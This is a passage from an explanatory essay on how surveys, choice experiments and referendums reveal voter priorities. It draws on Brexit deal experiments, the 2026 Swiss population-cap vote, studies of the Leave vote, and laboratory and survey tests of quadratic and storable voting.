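Respondents seem to value immigration control more here than in the King's College London experiment, perhaps because the designs differ. Grant and colleagues criticise Hobolt and colleagues for letting respondents choose to restrict EU citizens' movement into Britain without restricting Britons' movement into the EU. They also object to emotive phrases such as "no control". The first criticism is stronger, because a one-sided restriction is much more attractive than a mutual one and the EU was unlikely to agree to it.

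Hobolt and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty that affects many experiments of this kind. The average effect of a feature combines how many people want it with how much they care, so it needn't match what a majority wants. Suppose that 40% of voters always choose the deal with stricter immigration control. The other 60% mildly prefer free movement but care more about other features, so they choose the stricter deal 45% of the time. Overall, people choose the stricter deal 67% of the time:

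0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 45% = 67%

Yet free movement would win a vote on that issue alone by 60 to 40. We can still use the results to learn what would make a package popular, but we can't infer majority opinion on each issue from them.

A later experiment used fewer features, so it could compare every possible package. In *Majority of Brits want a soft Brexit compromise but Leave voters don't*, Hix, van der Linden and Pickup (2020) surveyed 5,593 people between March and May 2020, just after Britain formally left the EU. The 16 packages combined a softer or harder option on each of four issues: access to the EU market, regulation, movement of people and payments to the EU.

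The EU would never have accepted the two most popular packages overall, because they combined full market access with freedom from EU rules. Among packages that the researchers thought the EU might accept, the favourite had full market access, EU regulatory standards, free movement for highly skilled workers, and payments to take part in research and education programmes. Remain voters chose it in 89% of the comparisons that included it.

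Of the acceptable packages, Leave voters preferred the one that gave Britain control over its own regulations in return for tariffs and quotas on its exports. It allowed free movement for highly skilled workers but involved no payments. Leave voters chose it 61% of the time and Remain voters 25%. Leave voters chose the hardest package, equivalent to no deal, 53% of the time, and Remain voters 11%.

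Leave and Remain voters both preferred packages with few restrictions on exports, and both preferred an exception for skilled workers to a complete end to free movement. They disagreed over whether Britain should set its own standards, and Leave voters felt more strongly about this. On this issue, most Leave voters were prepared to accept a worse trading position for more control. *Where is the EU–UK relationship heading?* (Hix, van der Linden and colleagues, 2023), a journal article on the experiment, draws the same conclusion.

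Averaged over the packages' other features, people in England preferred Britain to set its own standards, while people in Scotland preferred to follow the EU's. Both groups still had the same favourite among the acceptable packages, which won 61% of its comparisons in England and 76% in Scotland.

Each of these percentages is the share of contests a package won against randomly chosen rivals. This is close to a Borda count, and it likewise depends on which other packages are on the list, including those the EU would have refused. A package that wins 61% of its comparisons could still lose a vote against a particular rival.

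### Which outcomes respect the vote

People may accept a result they dislike if they think the process authorised it. Hobolt and colleagues therefore also asked which of the two outcomes in each pair would respect the referendum result, and let people answer "both" or "neither".

On average, people thought that only about 30% of the outcomes would respect the vote. No single feature was enough to make an outcome acceptable to most people on either side. More surprisingly, whatever feature an outcome contained, Leave voters were less likely than Remain voters to say that it respected the vote, even though their side had won.

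Remain voters generally accepted that the country might have voted for policies they disliked, such as full control over immigration. Leave voters' judgements of what the country had voted for followed their own preferences much more closely, and they tended to reject anything close to membership. A Leave voter who wanted control over laws could therefore see a deal without it as a broken promise, whereas a Remain voter would see nearly any outcome as a loss.

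The 30% figure may understate the chances of compromise. Since the researchers combined the features at random, most outcomes contained something that a given voter would object to. A deal with all the features Leave voters favoured would probably have struck more of them as legitimate, but many Remain voters would have strongly opposed it.

### The same trade-offs ten years later

Opinion has moved towards the EU since these experiments, but the answers still depend on which side of the trade-off a question emphasises. King's College London's *The Brexit vote 10 years on* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 2,245 adults in May 2026. When the question was about trade, 53% said Britain should let EU citizens live and work there in return for access to the single market, up from 42% in 2016, and 31% disagreed. When the question was about sovereignty, 52% preferred full control over immigration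 even if it meant giving up a closer relationship with the EU, down from 55% in 2016, and 38% preferred the closer relationship.

At least 5% of respondents must have given both majority answers, and the true share could be far higher. These respondents could still have been consistent, because the first question offered a definite economic benefit, while the second offered only a closer relationship, which some people may value much less.

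A proposal for Britain to follow EU rules on food shows how far wording can move the result. UK in a Changing Europe compares three polls:

| What the question described | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A veterinary agreement that removes paperwork (BMG, January 2025) | 51% | 13% |
| Easier trade, but under EU law with little say over it (Ipsos, May 2026) | 38% | 24% |
| EU rules without border checks, or British rules with them (Redfield & Wilton, January 2025) | 36% | 45% |

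The first question mentions only the benefit, so it doesn't measure how people weigh trade against control. The third is the closest to a choice experiment because it describes both options in full, and it is the only one in which more people chose control. Different companies ran the polls at different times, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

Support for rejoining the EU also depends on the terms. It averaged 60% in polls during the first half of 2026, excluding people without a view. In a YouGov poll of July 2025 that Kellner describes, 54% supported rejoining and 32% opposed it when the question gave no conditions. When the question said that Britain might lose its old exemptions from major EU policies, such as the euro, support fell to 36% and opposition rose to 45%. Among Remain voters, support on those terms was 59%. Many people on both sides evidently still care about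 national control, even if they now think that leaving was a mistake.

In 2018 the most popular package was a compromise. In 2026, when researchers offered a customs union, a Swiss-style deal, the EEA or rejoining after a referendum, voters clearly preferred to rejoin. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier packages had no labels and left out Britain's influence over EU decisions. But many people who support a compromise seem to favour it only mildly. In May 2026, 70% of people favoured a closer relationship outside both the single market and the customs union, and only 26% favoured it strongly. Fewer people favoured rejoining, but 36% favoured it strongly.

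## Referendums: what actual votes reveal

Voters in a binding referendum have to live with the result, unlike participants in the British experiments. The Swiss usually hold several such votes a year. On 14 June 2026 they voted on whether to cap the country's population at 10 million, which meant weighing slower change at home against free movement and trade with the EU.

### A cap on the Swiss population

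Switzerland is outside the EU, but since 2002 EU citizens have been able to live and work there and Swiss citizens have been able to do the same in the EU. The population has since grown by about 1.7 million, to 9.1 million. The right-wing Swiss People's Party wanted to put a limit in the constitution. The Swiss Federal Council's *Popular initiative* (2026) explains how it would have worked:

- The permanent resident population would have to stay below 10 million until 2050.
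- If it passed 9.5 million before then, the government and parliament would have to act, particularly on asylum and family reunification. The government would also have to seek exemptions from international agreements that add to population growth.
- If it passed 10 million, Switzerland would have to end those agreements, including free movement with the EU after two years.

Ending free movement would also have cancelled a package of other agreements that give Swiss firms access to the EU market.

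According to Swissinfo's *Swiss voters reject proposal to cap population at ten million* (2026), the party blamed "uncontrolled" immigration for crowded trains, congested roads and a tight housing market, and said ending free movement would be a last resort. Almost all the other parties in parliament opposed the cap, as did the main employers' and trade union federations. They argued that hospitals and restaurants needed EU workers and that breaking with the EU, Switzerland's largest trading partner, would make the country poorer. Lavanchy (2026), in *Analysis of the Swiss vote against capping the population at 10 million*, mentions a projected loss of up to 520 billion francs in output over twenty years, which averages up to 26 billion a year, or about 2,900 francs per resident each year.

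The proposal lost, with 54.79% against, on a turnout of 58.86%, about ten points above the recent average. Reuters (2026) reported that voters had put economic stability and ties with the EU ahead of their worries about immigration. But both sides offered a kind of stability. A voter who wanted little to change could support the cap to keep her town as it was, or oppose it to keep her employer's staff and customers, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected stability.

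### What the two sides believed

After each national vote, the research institute gfs.bern surveys a random sample of eligible voters for the Swiss government. gfs.bern's *Analyse VOX Juin 2026* (2026) covers 3,305 people, who said whether they agreed with several campaign arguments:

| Argument | Yes voters who agreed | No voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Population growth is overloading housing, transport, schools and hospitals | 95% | 62% |
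| The agreements with the EU are important and must not be endangered | 42% | 89% |
| Switzerland depends on immigration for skilled workers | 38% | 89% |
| An arbitrary cap would harm the economy and so prosperity | 23% | 83% |

Most people on both sides thought that growth was straining the country. They disagreed much more about how much harm the cap would do. Only 23% of Yes voters, or about 10% of everyone who voted, expected to become poorer, so few Yes votes show that people valued a smaller population more than the income they would lose. Similarly, 42% of Yes voters didn't want to endanger the EU agreements, yet supported a proposal that could have ended them. Some presumably believed the party's assurance that the agreements would survive.

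These answers may exaggerate the role of beliefs. A supporter of the cap might have rejected the last argument because it called the cap "arbitrary". People also tend to adopt beliefs that suit a choice they have already made, and 73% said they had known from the start how they would vote.

Voters also explained their choice in their own words. Among Yes voters, 54% mentioned immigration and 52% mentioned effects of population growth, such as overcrowding and high rents. Only 6% mentioned sovereignty, so national control seems to have mattered much less here than in the argument over Brexit. Among No voters, 54% criticised the proposal itself, often as inhumane or ineffective, while 33% gave an economic reason and 32% mentioned relations with other countries. Two thirds of No voters didn't mention the economy unprompted, which suggests that protecting growth wasn't their main aim.

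Values also divided the two sides. Among people who wanted a Switzerland that protects its traditions, 83% supported the cap, compared with 14% of those who wanted one that moves with the times. This question is the survey's closest measure of how much people value stability, and few others separated voters so sharply. But wanting to protect traditions could mean disliking rapid change or disliking foreigners, and the people who wanted this may also have been the ones who doubted that the cap would be costly.

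Support fell from 58% in households earning less than 5,000 francs a month to 34% in those earning more than 11,000. Personal stakes could explain this, since people on low incomes may suffer more from rising rents. But support varied more by education, from 60% among people who had done an apprenticeship to 26% among graduates.

The evidence on age is contradictory. gfs.bern found that support rose from 33% among people under 30 to 50% among those aged 70 and over. LeeWas' *20 Minuten-/Tamedia-Nachbefragung* (2026), an online survey of 26,205 people, found 48% support among those under 35 and 40% among those aged 65 and over. The gfs.bern figures are probably more reliable, because gfs.bern chose people at random and let them answer on paper. Older people who fill in online surveys may differ from those who don't. The two surveys agree almost exactly on graduates, so the problem doesn't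 affect every comparison.

### Town and country

Support for the cap was lowest in cities, which suggests that people did not vote on the crowding around them. LeeWas found 36% in favour in cities, 45% in suburbs and 51% in the countryside. Basel-City rejected the cap most firmly, with 73.5% against, and about two thirds of voters in Geneva, Vaud and Neuchâtel also voted No. Appenzell Inner Rhodes, a small rural canton, supported it most strongly, with 65.9% in favour.

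Canton-wide results hide much of this division. Kanton Uri's *Abstimmung Bund vom 14. Juni 2026* (2026) records 59.9% support across the mountain canton, but 43% in its capital, Altdorf, and about 86% in the village of Spiringen. In the canton of Zug, support ranged from 40% in the city to 61% in Oberägeri (Kanton Zug's *Volksinitiative «Keine 10-Millionen-Schweiz! (Nachhaltigkeitsinitiative)»* (2026)).

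Villagers may place more weight on keeping their surroundings as they are, and people who like change may move to cities. City employers also rely more on foreign staff, so economic interests could produce the same difference between village and city votes. Urs Bieri, a political scientist at gfs.bern, says in Swissinfo's *Swiss say ‘no’ to population cap but want solutions-driven debate on migration* (2026) that some city-dwellers voted for the cap because of crowding. He says the campaign's focus on trains and housing won over people who couldn't find a flat or a seat on a morning train, some of them perhaps on the left.

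### The double majority

Because the population cap would have changed the constitution, it needed a majority of both voters and cantons. Of the 26 cantons, 20 count as one vote each and six count as half, so a proposal must win at least 12 of the 23 cantonal votes. The cap won 10, so it would have failed even if a narrow majority of voters had supported it.

This rule sometimes decides the result. In November 2020, 50.7% of voters supported an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. Ordinary laws need only a majority of voters. In March 2026, a law to tax husbands and wives separately passed with 54% of the vote, although the cantons rejected it by 13 to 10, the same split as on the population cap.

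The double majority gives people in small cantons far more influence than people in large ones. A voter in Appenzell Inner Rhodes counts for roughly 40 times as much in the cantonal tally as a voter in Zurich. The double majority does less for other regional minorities. French speakers are a majority in only six cantons, about half the number they would need to block a proposal by themselves. Basel-City has many more people than Appenzell Inner Rhodes but also has only half a cantonal vote.

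The rule also protects regions only against change. In June 2026 many rural cantons wanted a change and couldn't get it, and Appenzell Inner Rhodes had no power to set its own limit on EU immigration. If the cap had narrowly passed both tests, Basel-City would have lost free movement despite voting almost three to one to keep it. Someone who values local control might prefer to let each canton decide, but that would be hard to do for immigration, since people can move between cantons.

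### The immigration initiative of 2014

In February 2014, Swiss voters had accepted an earlier initiative by the same party, "Against mass immigration". It won a majority of cantons and 50.3% of the vote, a lead of fewer than 20,000 votes out of nearly three million. It required the government to set yearly quotas for immigrants, give Swiss residents priority for jobs and renegotiate any conflicting treaty within three years.

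The EU refused to negotiate over the principle of free movement. In December 2016, parliament passed a law that set no quotas and left free movement in place. The law required employers in occupations with high unemployment to report vacancies to job centres, which gave registered jobseekers a head start. Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from Switzerland’s population cap vote* (2026) traces the 2026 proposal to the party's long frustration over this outcome.

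The party had a good case that parliament had ignored the vote, since the constitution now called for quotas. But in 2009, 59.6% of voters had approved extending free movement to Bulgaria and Romania (blue News, 2026). The 2014 text also had no provision for what should happen if the EU refused to negotiate. Voters could want both quotas and the EU agreements, and they had never had to choose between the two in a vote.

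Later initiatives were more explicit about free movement:

| Vote | What a Yes would mean for free movement | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Renegotiate it to allow quotas | 50.3% |
| 2020 | End it, within about a year if talks failed | 38.3% |
| 2026 | End it if the population passed 10 million | 45.2% |

Support was lowest when the loss of free movement was most certain. This suggests that some voters want less immigration only if they can keep the EU agreements. Three votes can't establish this, because other things changed between them. The 2020 vote took place during the pandemic, and Bieri thinks people probably worried more about annoying the EU in 2026 than in 2014.

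### The Brexit vote

The British referendum of 23 June 2016 left the terms even more open, because the ballot paper asked only whether to remain in the EU or leave. Leave won with 51.9% on a turnout of 72.2%. It received 53% of the vote in England and in Wales, but only 38% in Scotland, 44% in Northern Ireland and 40% in London.

In a large YouGov survey after the vote, 29% of people aged 18 to 24 supported Leave, compared with 64% of those aged 65 and over. The gap by education was just as large, at 32% among graduates and 70% among people whose highest qualifications were school exams taken at 16. These differences overlap, because older people are less likely to have a degree. *An Unconsidered Leave?* (Costa-Font and Cowell, 2024) summarises work by Becker and colleagues, who found that an area's demography and mix of industries best predicted its result. Areas with older and less educated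 people and more manufacturing jobs leaned towards Leave.

The experiments described above showed that Leave voters wanted different kinds of Brexit. As in Ostrogorski's paradox, a majority for a package of policies doesn't imply a majority for each policy in it, and in 2016 voters couldn't be sure which policies Leave would bring.

### Chinese imports and rapid immigration

One explanation for the Leave vote is that trade had damaged some places more than others. In *Global Competition and Brexit*, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2018) compared British regions by their exposure to the growth in Chinese imports since about 1990. They weighted import growth in each industry more heavily in regions where that industry had employed more people. To rule out purely British causes of the rise in imports, they used the growth of Chinese imports to the United States as a check. The Leave share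 was about two percentage points higher in a region whose exposure was one standard deviation higher than that of an otherwise similar region.

Leave won with 51.9% of the vote, so a difference of two percentage points is large. If every region's exposure had been one standard deviation lower and the relationship had held, the result would have been close to a tie.

People in the affected regions tended to vote Leave whether or not their own jobs were exposed to competition from China, so they may have been reacting to their region's decline rather than to a personal stake. Leaving the EU also couldn't undo that competition, and many prominent Leave campaigners wanted freer trade with the rest of the world. The finding therefore fits an explanation based on beliefs, in which voters blamed the EU for a decline it hadn't caused, at least as well as one based on what they stood to gain. It could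 also reflect a loss of confidence in whoever was in charge.

Matthew Goodwin and Oliver Heath (2016) compared referendum results with census data and found that 18 of the 20 places with the most EU migrants voted Remain. But places where EU migration had suddenly increased over the previous ten years were more likely to favour Leave. *The Economist* (2016) calculated that 94% of areas where the foreign-born population had more than tripled between 2001 and 2014 voted Leave, compared with about 69% of all areas. In one of these areas, the Lincolnshire town of Boston, nearly 76% voted Leave, the highest share in the country.

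We would expect this pattern if people value stability, since someone used to living among immigrants has less to adjust to when more arrive. But the 94% figure is weak evidence for it. The number of immigrants can triple easily only where there were few to begin with. In a town of a given size, an increase from 2% of residents to 6% triples the number of immigrants, while an increase from 30% to 38% adds twice as many people but raises the number by only about a quarter. Places with few immigrants also often had the older and less educated populations that voted Leave anyway.

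After accounting for other regional differences, Colantone and Stanig found no link between Leave support and either the number of immigrants in a region or the number arriving. They found a link only for immigrants from countries that had joined the EU since 2004, mostly in eastern Europe. The evidence that the pace of immigration mattered is therefore weaker than the evidence on trade. Even if the link is real, it could come from pressure on schools and rents, a wish for familiar surroundings or hostility towards a particular group.

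Costa-Font and Cowell tried to measure people's dislike of inequality directly. In autumn 2017 they asked 2,049 British adults which of two imaginary societies would be better for a grandchild whose social position they didn't know. One society was richer on average and the other was usually more equal, so the choice showed how much people disliked inequality regardless of their own position. Men whose dislike was one standard deviation stronger were on average 5% less likely to have voted Leave. There was no clear effect among women, so the result needs confirming, but it is some evidence that values, as well as voters' own circumstances, influenced the vote.

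### Leave voters who could afford the risk

Green and Pahontu argue in *Mind the Gap* that wealth made people more willing to vote Leave, because someone with a valuable house is better placed to take a risk. Commentators, by contrast, often describe Leave voters as people whom economic growth had left behind.

Suppose two people each have an income of £20,000 and think that Brexit has a one-in-four chance of costing them £5,000. Each values national control at 5 points. The first has no wealth, and the second has £80,000 to draw on. If the benefit of an extra pound is inversely proportional to what a person has available, losing £5,000 is equivalent to losing about 29 points for the first person and about 5 for the second. Their expected losses are therefore about 7 points and 1 point. The first votes Remain and the second votes Leave, although they have the same income, beliefs and desire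 for control.

Green and Pahontu tested the idea in three ways. In a 2018 survey of 7,627 people, those with one standard deviation more property wealth were 1.3 points more likely to support Leave, after allowing for income, age, education and other differences. People with higher incomes were less likely to support Leave. Savings made no clear difference, perhaps because British households typically have much less in savings than in property.

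The second test used a Bank of England survey that questioned some of the same people more than once between 2016 and 2018. When a person's property wealth rose by one standard deviation, support for Leave rose by 6 or 7 points. This method is better because comparing people with themselves rules out fixed differences in personality or upbringing. But the data contain 6,242 answers from 5,230 people, so at most about 1,000 people answered more than once, and few of those changed sides. The estimate is therefore much less precise than one would expect from 5,230 respondents.

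In the third test, Green and Pahontu asked a random half of about 15,000 people to imagine that they had just won a £1 million house. This group was slightly more satisfied with the vote to leave than the other half, by 0.2 to 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and about 5% more willing to take a new job that might raise or cut their income. Imagining a house is a poor substitute for owning one, but it is useful to see the effect in an experiment.

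Wealthier people in the surveys were more likely to expect Brexit to leave their own finances unchanged, but no more likely to expect this for the country. That fits the insurance explanation better than the idea that wealthy people were more optimistic about Brexit. These effects are all modest, and Leave voters were no wealthier on average than Remain voters.

The study gives reason to doubt that votes show people's priorities. A poor Remain voter may want national control just as much as a wealthy Leave voter but be unable to risk a year of lower income. If so, a referendum result understates how much people without savings want change. In the model of uncertain winners described earlier, people reject a reform because they don't expect to gain. Here, they may expect to gain overall but be unable to bear the possible loss. In both cases, offering to protect people's incomes could win votes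 for reform without changing anyone's values.

Green and Pahontu also show that inferring individual behaviour from local results can be misleading. Poorer areas were more likely to support Leave, but within both poorer and richer areas, wealthier people were more likely to support it. Suppose that 56% of homeowners and 52% of renters vote Leave in a poor town, while 46% of homeowners and 42% of renters do in a rich one. The poor town will have the higher Leave vote whatever the mix of homeowners and renters in each, and someone who saw only the two totals might wrongly conclude that poverty made individuals vote Leave. The same caution applies to the studies of trade and immigration, except where researchers also had data on individuals.

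### Turnout and campaigns

A referendum records only the views of those who vote, and they can differ greatly from the people the decision affects. In Switzerland's June 2026 vote on the cap, turnout was 77% among citizens aged 70 and over and below 50% among those under 40. It was 72% among graduates and 38% among people who had left education after compulsory schooling. Full turnout might have helped either side, since young people mostly opposed the cap and less educated people mostly supported it.

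About a quarter of Switzerland's residents are not citizens and couldn't vote on a proposal that was largely about immigration. Of the whole population, including children and others without a vote, about 20% voted No and about 16% voted Yes. Britain's referendum likewise excluded most EU citizens living there, many of whom had more at stake than the average voter.

Campaigns affect what voters believe about a proposal. Reuters describes Swiss posters claiming that only 10% of immigrants were the skilled workers the country needed, and opposing posters showing a smiling Donald Trump with the question "Breaking with Europe, now of all times?" The two sides declared over 15 million francs of spending, a record for a popular initiative since disclosure became compulsory. Media coverage was strongly negative towards the cap, according to *Abstimmungsmonitor Juni 2026* (2026), a study by fög,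 a research centre at the University of Zurich.

It is hard to tell how much any of this mattered. In a December 2025 poll, 48% favoured the cap and 41% opposed it, so undecided voters seem to have moved mostly towards No. Swiss initiatives often lose support as voters hear more about their drawbacks, which can happen because the criticisms are true or because they are frightening. In the gfs.bern survey, 27% said they decided during the campaign or at the last moment, easily enough to have changed the result.

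### When votes and surveys disagree

Referendums can reveal support that polls miss. Swiss voters banned new minarets in 2009 and accepted the immigration initiative in 2014, although polls had pointed to defeat for both measures, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Population Cap Opponents Gain Lead for First Time in Polls* (2026). Some people may have hidden their views from pollsters, and others may have decided late or been more likely to vote. In 2026 polls suggested a close contest over the population cap, but it lost by almost ten points.

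A vote also shows whether people will accept a particular policy together with its consequences. After the 2014 result, Switzerland held back from extending free movement to Croatia, and the EU restricted Swiss access to European research funding and student exchanges. A poll showing support for immigration quotas would not have had these effects. When voters rejected an end to free movement in 2020 and again in 2026, they had seen how the EU might respond, so those votes are better evidence of what they would accept than answers to a general question about immigration.

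Survey answers and votes differed especially widely on Swiss neutrality. In gfs.bern's survey after the June 2026 vote, a little over half of voters said they wanted Switzerland to stay neutral in world affairs, and many others took a position in between. In September, 70% rejected an initiative to put stricter neutrality in the constitution. Turnout was lower than in June, but that can't account for most of the gap. The survey question was about neutrality in general, whereas the initiative would have limited Switzerland's cooperation with NATO.

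## Tests of voting methods that record how much people care

An ordinary ballot gives each voter one vote on a question, whether she could lose her home over the result or has barely thought about it. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 voters would each gain £100 from a road scheme and the other 40 would each lose £200. The scheme passes 60 to 40, although the minority loses £8,000 in total and the majority gains only £6,000. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this the problem of intensity in 1956 and saw no realistic way to solve it.

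The protections for minorities described so far don't measure how much people care. Decentralisation helps only minorities who live near each other, and the Swiss double majority gives voters in small cantons extra weight whether or not they care about the question.

### Quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting, people buy votes with credits, and n votes on a question cost n² credits. The first vote therefore costs 1 credit, the second 3 more and the third 5 more. A sensible voter keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to her. Someone who values each extra vote at 2 credits buys one, and someone who values each at 4 credits buys two.

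More generally, an extra vote is worth the chance that it changes the result (p) multiplied by how much the voter cares about the result (v). If people can buy fractions of a vote, the marginal cost of the nth vote is 2n, so a voter stops when:

2n = p × v

If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care, and the side with more at stake wins. Other pricing rules don't have this effect. If n votes cost n³ credits, someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many votes. If every vote cost one credit, anyone who valued an extra vote at more than a credit would keep buying, and everyone else would buy none.

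In the road example, the 60 supporters each buy one vote and the 40 opponents each buy two. The opponents win by 80 votes to 60, but they spend 160 credits while the supporters spend 60. If the opponents cared only 1.4 times as much as the supporters, they would buy 56 votes and lose. Quadratic voting would also reverse the majority's choice of X over Y in the three-group example. The 35 local-first voters have twice as much at stake as the other 65, so they buy 70 votes for Y while the others buy 65 for X.

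Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, show that p is not the same for everyone, but that the expected loss of welfare, as a share of what is at stake, still shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. In their model, voters choose between two options and pay for votes with money. Each voter knows only her own stake, but everyone knows how stakes are distributed. Stakes are bounded and independent of each other. For mathematical convenience, a near-tie produces a result somewhere between the two options.

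The difficult case is when one side has more at stake on average, because one voter on the other side with an extreme stake may then buy enough votes to overturn the result. This can happen in equilibrium, but doubling the electorate roughly halves the chance that such a voter exists.

Voters' stakes are often not independent. A factory closure, for example, affects a whole town at once. Kaplow and Kominers (2017), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, also doubt that people would make such refined calculations. They expect social and psychological forces to mostly determine how people vote. If they are right, we can learn little about real elections from the theorem and have to rely on tests.

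### Surveys with a budget of credits

Survey researchers give people credits instead of asking for money, and let them spread the credits over several issues. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) reports a February 2016 survey of registered American voters on ten proposals, such as raising the minimum wage and banning nearly all abortions. The researchers randomly assigned people to use an ordinary seven-point scale (1,095 completed the survey), quadratic voting with 100 credits (1,048), or both in turn (1,055).

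Among people who used both methods, 13% took a strong position on at least eight of the ten issues on the ordinary scale, compared with 7% with credits, where three or more votes counted as strong. Three votes on each of the ten issues would have used only 90 credits, so the budget didn't force this drop. People using credits revised their answers on about a third of the issues, compared with 8% on the ordinary scale.

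Under both methods, about 42% of strong supporters wanted information on how to take action. But people who had bought four or more votes were more likely to want it than those who had bought three, a difference that the ordinary scale couldn't show because it put both groups in one category.

In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) tested whether quadratic votes predict behaviour that takes more money or effort than answering a survey. In October 2018 they asked 3,551 American adults about ten policies. Some answered on an ordinary scale, some also said how important each issue was to them, and some had 100 credits to spend on quadratic votes. Everyone then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize to give to groups campaigning on gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them could write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage.

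Quadratic votes predicted donations clearly better than the ordinary scale. They also seemed to predict letter-writing better, though those estimates were less certain because there were fewer people. Adding a question about importance improved predictions less consistently, but the later tasks did not show a clear difference between that method and quadratic voting.

The survey also suggests that voters' personal stakes affect how much they care about a policy. On the ordinary scale, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women, so the answers barely distinguished women from men. With credits, people who cast more votes for equal pay were more likely to be women. People who had just had children or planned to have them also cast more votes for parental leave. Polls that don't measure intensity may therefore understate the importance of self-interest.

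### Wealth, collusion and complexity

If voters pay with real money, the rich can buy more influence. If a pound is worth a quarter as much to someone on £80,000 as to someone on £20,000, the richer person will buy four times as many votes when both care equally. In *One Man, One Bid*, Goeree and Zhang (2016) propose paying each voter the average of what the others paid. This compensates people who buy few votes, but a pound is still worth less to the richer voter.

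Giving everyone the same number of credits solves this problem, but it treats everyone as having the same total amount of concern. A voter who cares mildly about one question and not at all about the rest can spend all 100 credits on it and cast ten votes, while a voter who cares strongly about ten questions and splits the credits evenly gets about three votes on each. Whoever chooses the questions also affects the results, because people who spend credits on an added question have fewer left for the others.

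Under quadratic voting, people can get more votes for their credits by colluding. One person spends 100 credits to cast ten votes, but ten people who agree to cast one each spend only ten credits in total. This favours organised groups and gives people with strong views a reason to pay their friends to vote. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) notes Weyl's finding that the method is somewhat robust to certain forms of collusion, but that is weak assurance for a national vote.

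Complexity seems a smaller problem, at least in surveys. In Cavaillé and colleagues' study, 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic version, compared with 1% for the others. Quarfoot and colleagues found similar completion rates for both methods. People rated quadratic voting 7.9 out of 10 and the ordinary scale 8.5, and some complained that the budget stopped them from saying how they really felt.

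A voter can use credits to trade influence over a building programme for influence over local powers. But her votes on a single proposal don't show whether she cares about growth, control or stability, since one proposal can affect all three. No test described here settled a national decision. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* describes a pilot in Harlem that let people vote on small local spending proposals, one of which received 136 votes and $1,000. RadicalxChange, which promotes quadratic voting, judged it secure and practical.

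### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella has developed a simpler method called storable votes. Each voter has one ordinary vote on every question, plus one or more bonus votes to use wherever they like. A minority can win on a question if its members care enough to use their bonus votes there and the majority mostly uses its own elsewhere.

Suppose 100 voters each have one vote on each of two questions, local powers and house building, plus a bonus vote to add to either. On both questions, 60 voters take one side and 40 take the other. All 40 in the minority use their bonus vote on local powers, while 45 of the majority use theirs on house building and 15 on local powers. The minority wins on local powers by 80 to 75 and loses on house building by 105 to 40. Unlike decentralisation, bonus votes can protect a minority scattered across the country.

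Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, tested the method on students in laboratories. In most sessions, groups of five voted on two proposals in turn, with three members always on one side and two on the other. Everyone had two bonus votes. A computer assigned how much each result was worth to each player, and players earned money when their side won. Under majority rule the two would always lose. The table gives the theory's predictions for storable votes, with welfare on a scale where tossing a coin for each decision scores 0% and always choosing the side with more at stake scores 100%:

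| | Each player's stake is independent | Players on the same side have equal stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the minority wins | 19% | 25% |
| Welfare with storable votes | 71% | 60% |
| Welfare with majority rule | 75% | 53% |

Storable votes raise total welfare more when people on the same side feel equally strongly. If each person's stakes are independent of everyone else's, strong and weak feelings tend to average out within each side, so the larger side usually has more at stake anyway. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman report that the minority's win rate and share of earnings were about as predicted.

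People also don't need to work out the perfect strategy. Columbia University's *Storable votes* summarises an earlier laboratory study in which players used more votes when they cared more but didn't follow the exact equilibrium. Total welfare still came close to the prediction.

Researchers can't assign preferences outside the laboratory, so Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues surveyed voters in student elections at two Columbia University schools in 2006 (*Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections*, 2010). They asked voters how much they cared about each two-way contest and where they would use a single bonus vote. After removing unusable answers, they had 276 responses from one school and 502 from the other.

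The bonus votes would not have changed any result. In the contest for academic affairs representative, for example, Alidad had 230 supporters in the sample and Ehizoje had 195. Ehizoje's supporters cared more about the contest, rating it 6.1 out of 10 on average against 4.9, so their ratings added up to slightly more. But they would have cast only eight more bonus votes than Alidad's supporters, far too few for Ehizoje to win.

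The researchers then simulated many elections by drawing voters at random from the survey responses. When the minority cared particularly strongly, it won at least one contest in 15–30% of simulations, and total welfare rose in 85–95% of the cases where it won. The effect was smaller and less consistent when both sides cared equally. The bonus vote was hypothetical, and the students who answered the survey were more engaged than other voters.

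Cumulative voting applies a similar idea to electing several representatives. Each voter has as many votes as there are seats and can give several to one candidate. *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2021) reports a laboratory test in which voting was costly, and the results supported both effects named in the title.

### Four California propositions

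*Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019) reports a May 2016 test of both methods on four proposals that Californians might have voted on that November. The proposals concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. People recruited online divided 100 points between the proposals to show how much they cared about each. Then 306 of them used a bonus vote, and 313 used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5 or one worth 2, with each vote on a different proposal.

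Neither method changed any of the four results. Casella and Sanchez then ran 10,000 simulated elections for each method, drawing voters from the sample that had used it and trying several assumptions about how they would vote:

| Average across the simulations | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| A minority won at least one proposal | 35% | 30% |
| Welfare under majority rule | 72% | 95% |
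| Welfare under the new method | 86% | 98% |
| Welfare fell, when a minority won | 11% | 31% |

Welfare is measured on the same scale as in the laboratory test. By chance, majority rule did much better in one sample than in the other, so the columns don't show which new method is better. Neither method's average welfare differed from majority rule's by a statistically significant amount. Both methods made voters more equal in how many proposals went their way.

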